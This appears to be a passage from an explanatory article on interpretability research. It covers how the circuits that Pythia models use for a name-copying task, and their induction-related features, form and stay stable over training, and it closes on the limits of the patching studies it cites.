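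To see whether the algorithm had changed, they first worked out how the finished model solves the name task. Some heads detect the repeated name. Others, called S-inhibition heads, use this to steer the name movers away from it. The name movers then copy the remaining name, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated one. For each step, the researchers measured

(effect of disabling the heads in that role) / (effect of disabling every component that could affect the same step)

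These ratios stayed fairly constant once the circuit had formed, generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the output. They did not shift suddenly when individual heads changed roles. The method selects heads at each checkpoint by testing whether they perform a given role, so it shows that the same division of labour continued to explain most of the behaviour. It could have missed changes in finer details or in the behaviour that the circuit doesn't explain.

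Circuits in larger models had more components and were usually more stable, but the set of components could still change substantially late in training. A list of the heads responsible for a behaviour may therefore become outdated sooner than a description of what they do.

More recent work also suggests that the timing is regular. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) compares Pythia models with 14 million parameters that started from different random weights. Heads that attend to the previous token emerged at roughly the same checkpoints in each. But among the features that Ge and colleagues tracked in Pythia, those that help continue a repeated sequence mostly appeared after step 10,000 (about 21 billion tokens), well after the induction heads. A head can therefore begin to perform its role long before most of the related features have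 formed.

The newer tests of patching have not settled how reliable the circuits at each checkpoint are. Liu and Chen worked with finished models, as did Kadu and colleagues. Tigges and colleagues also studied only one family of models, on tasks simple enough for small models. They think it very possible that harder tasks, which a model can solve in more than one way, will show different trends.
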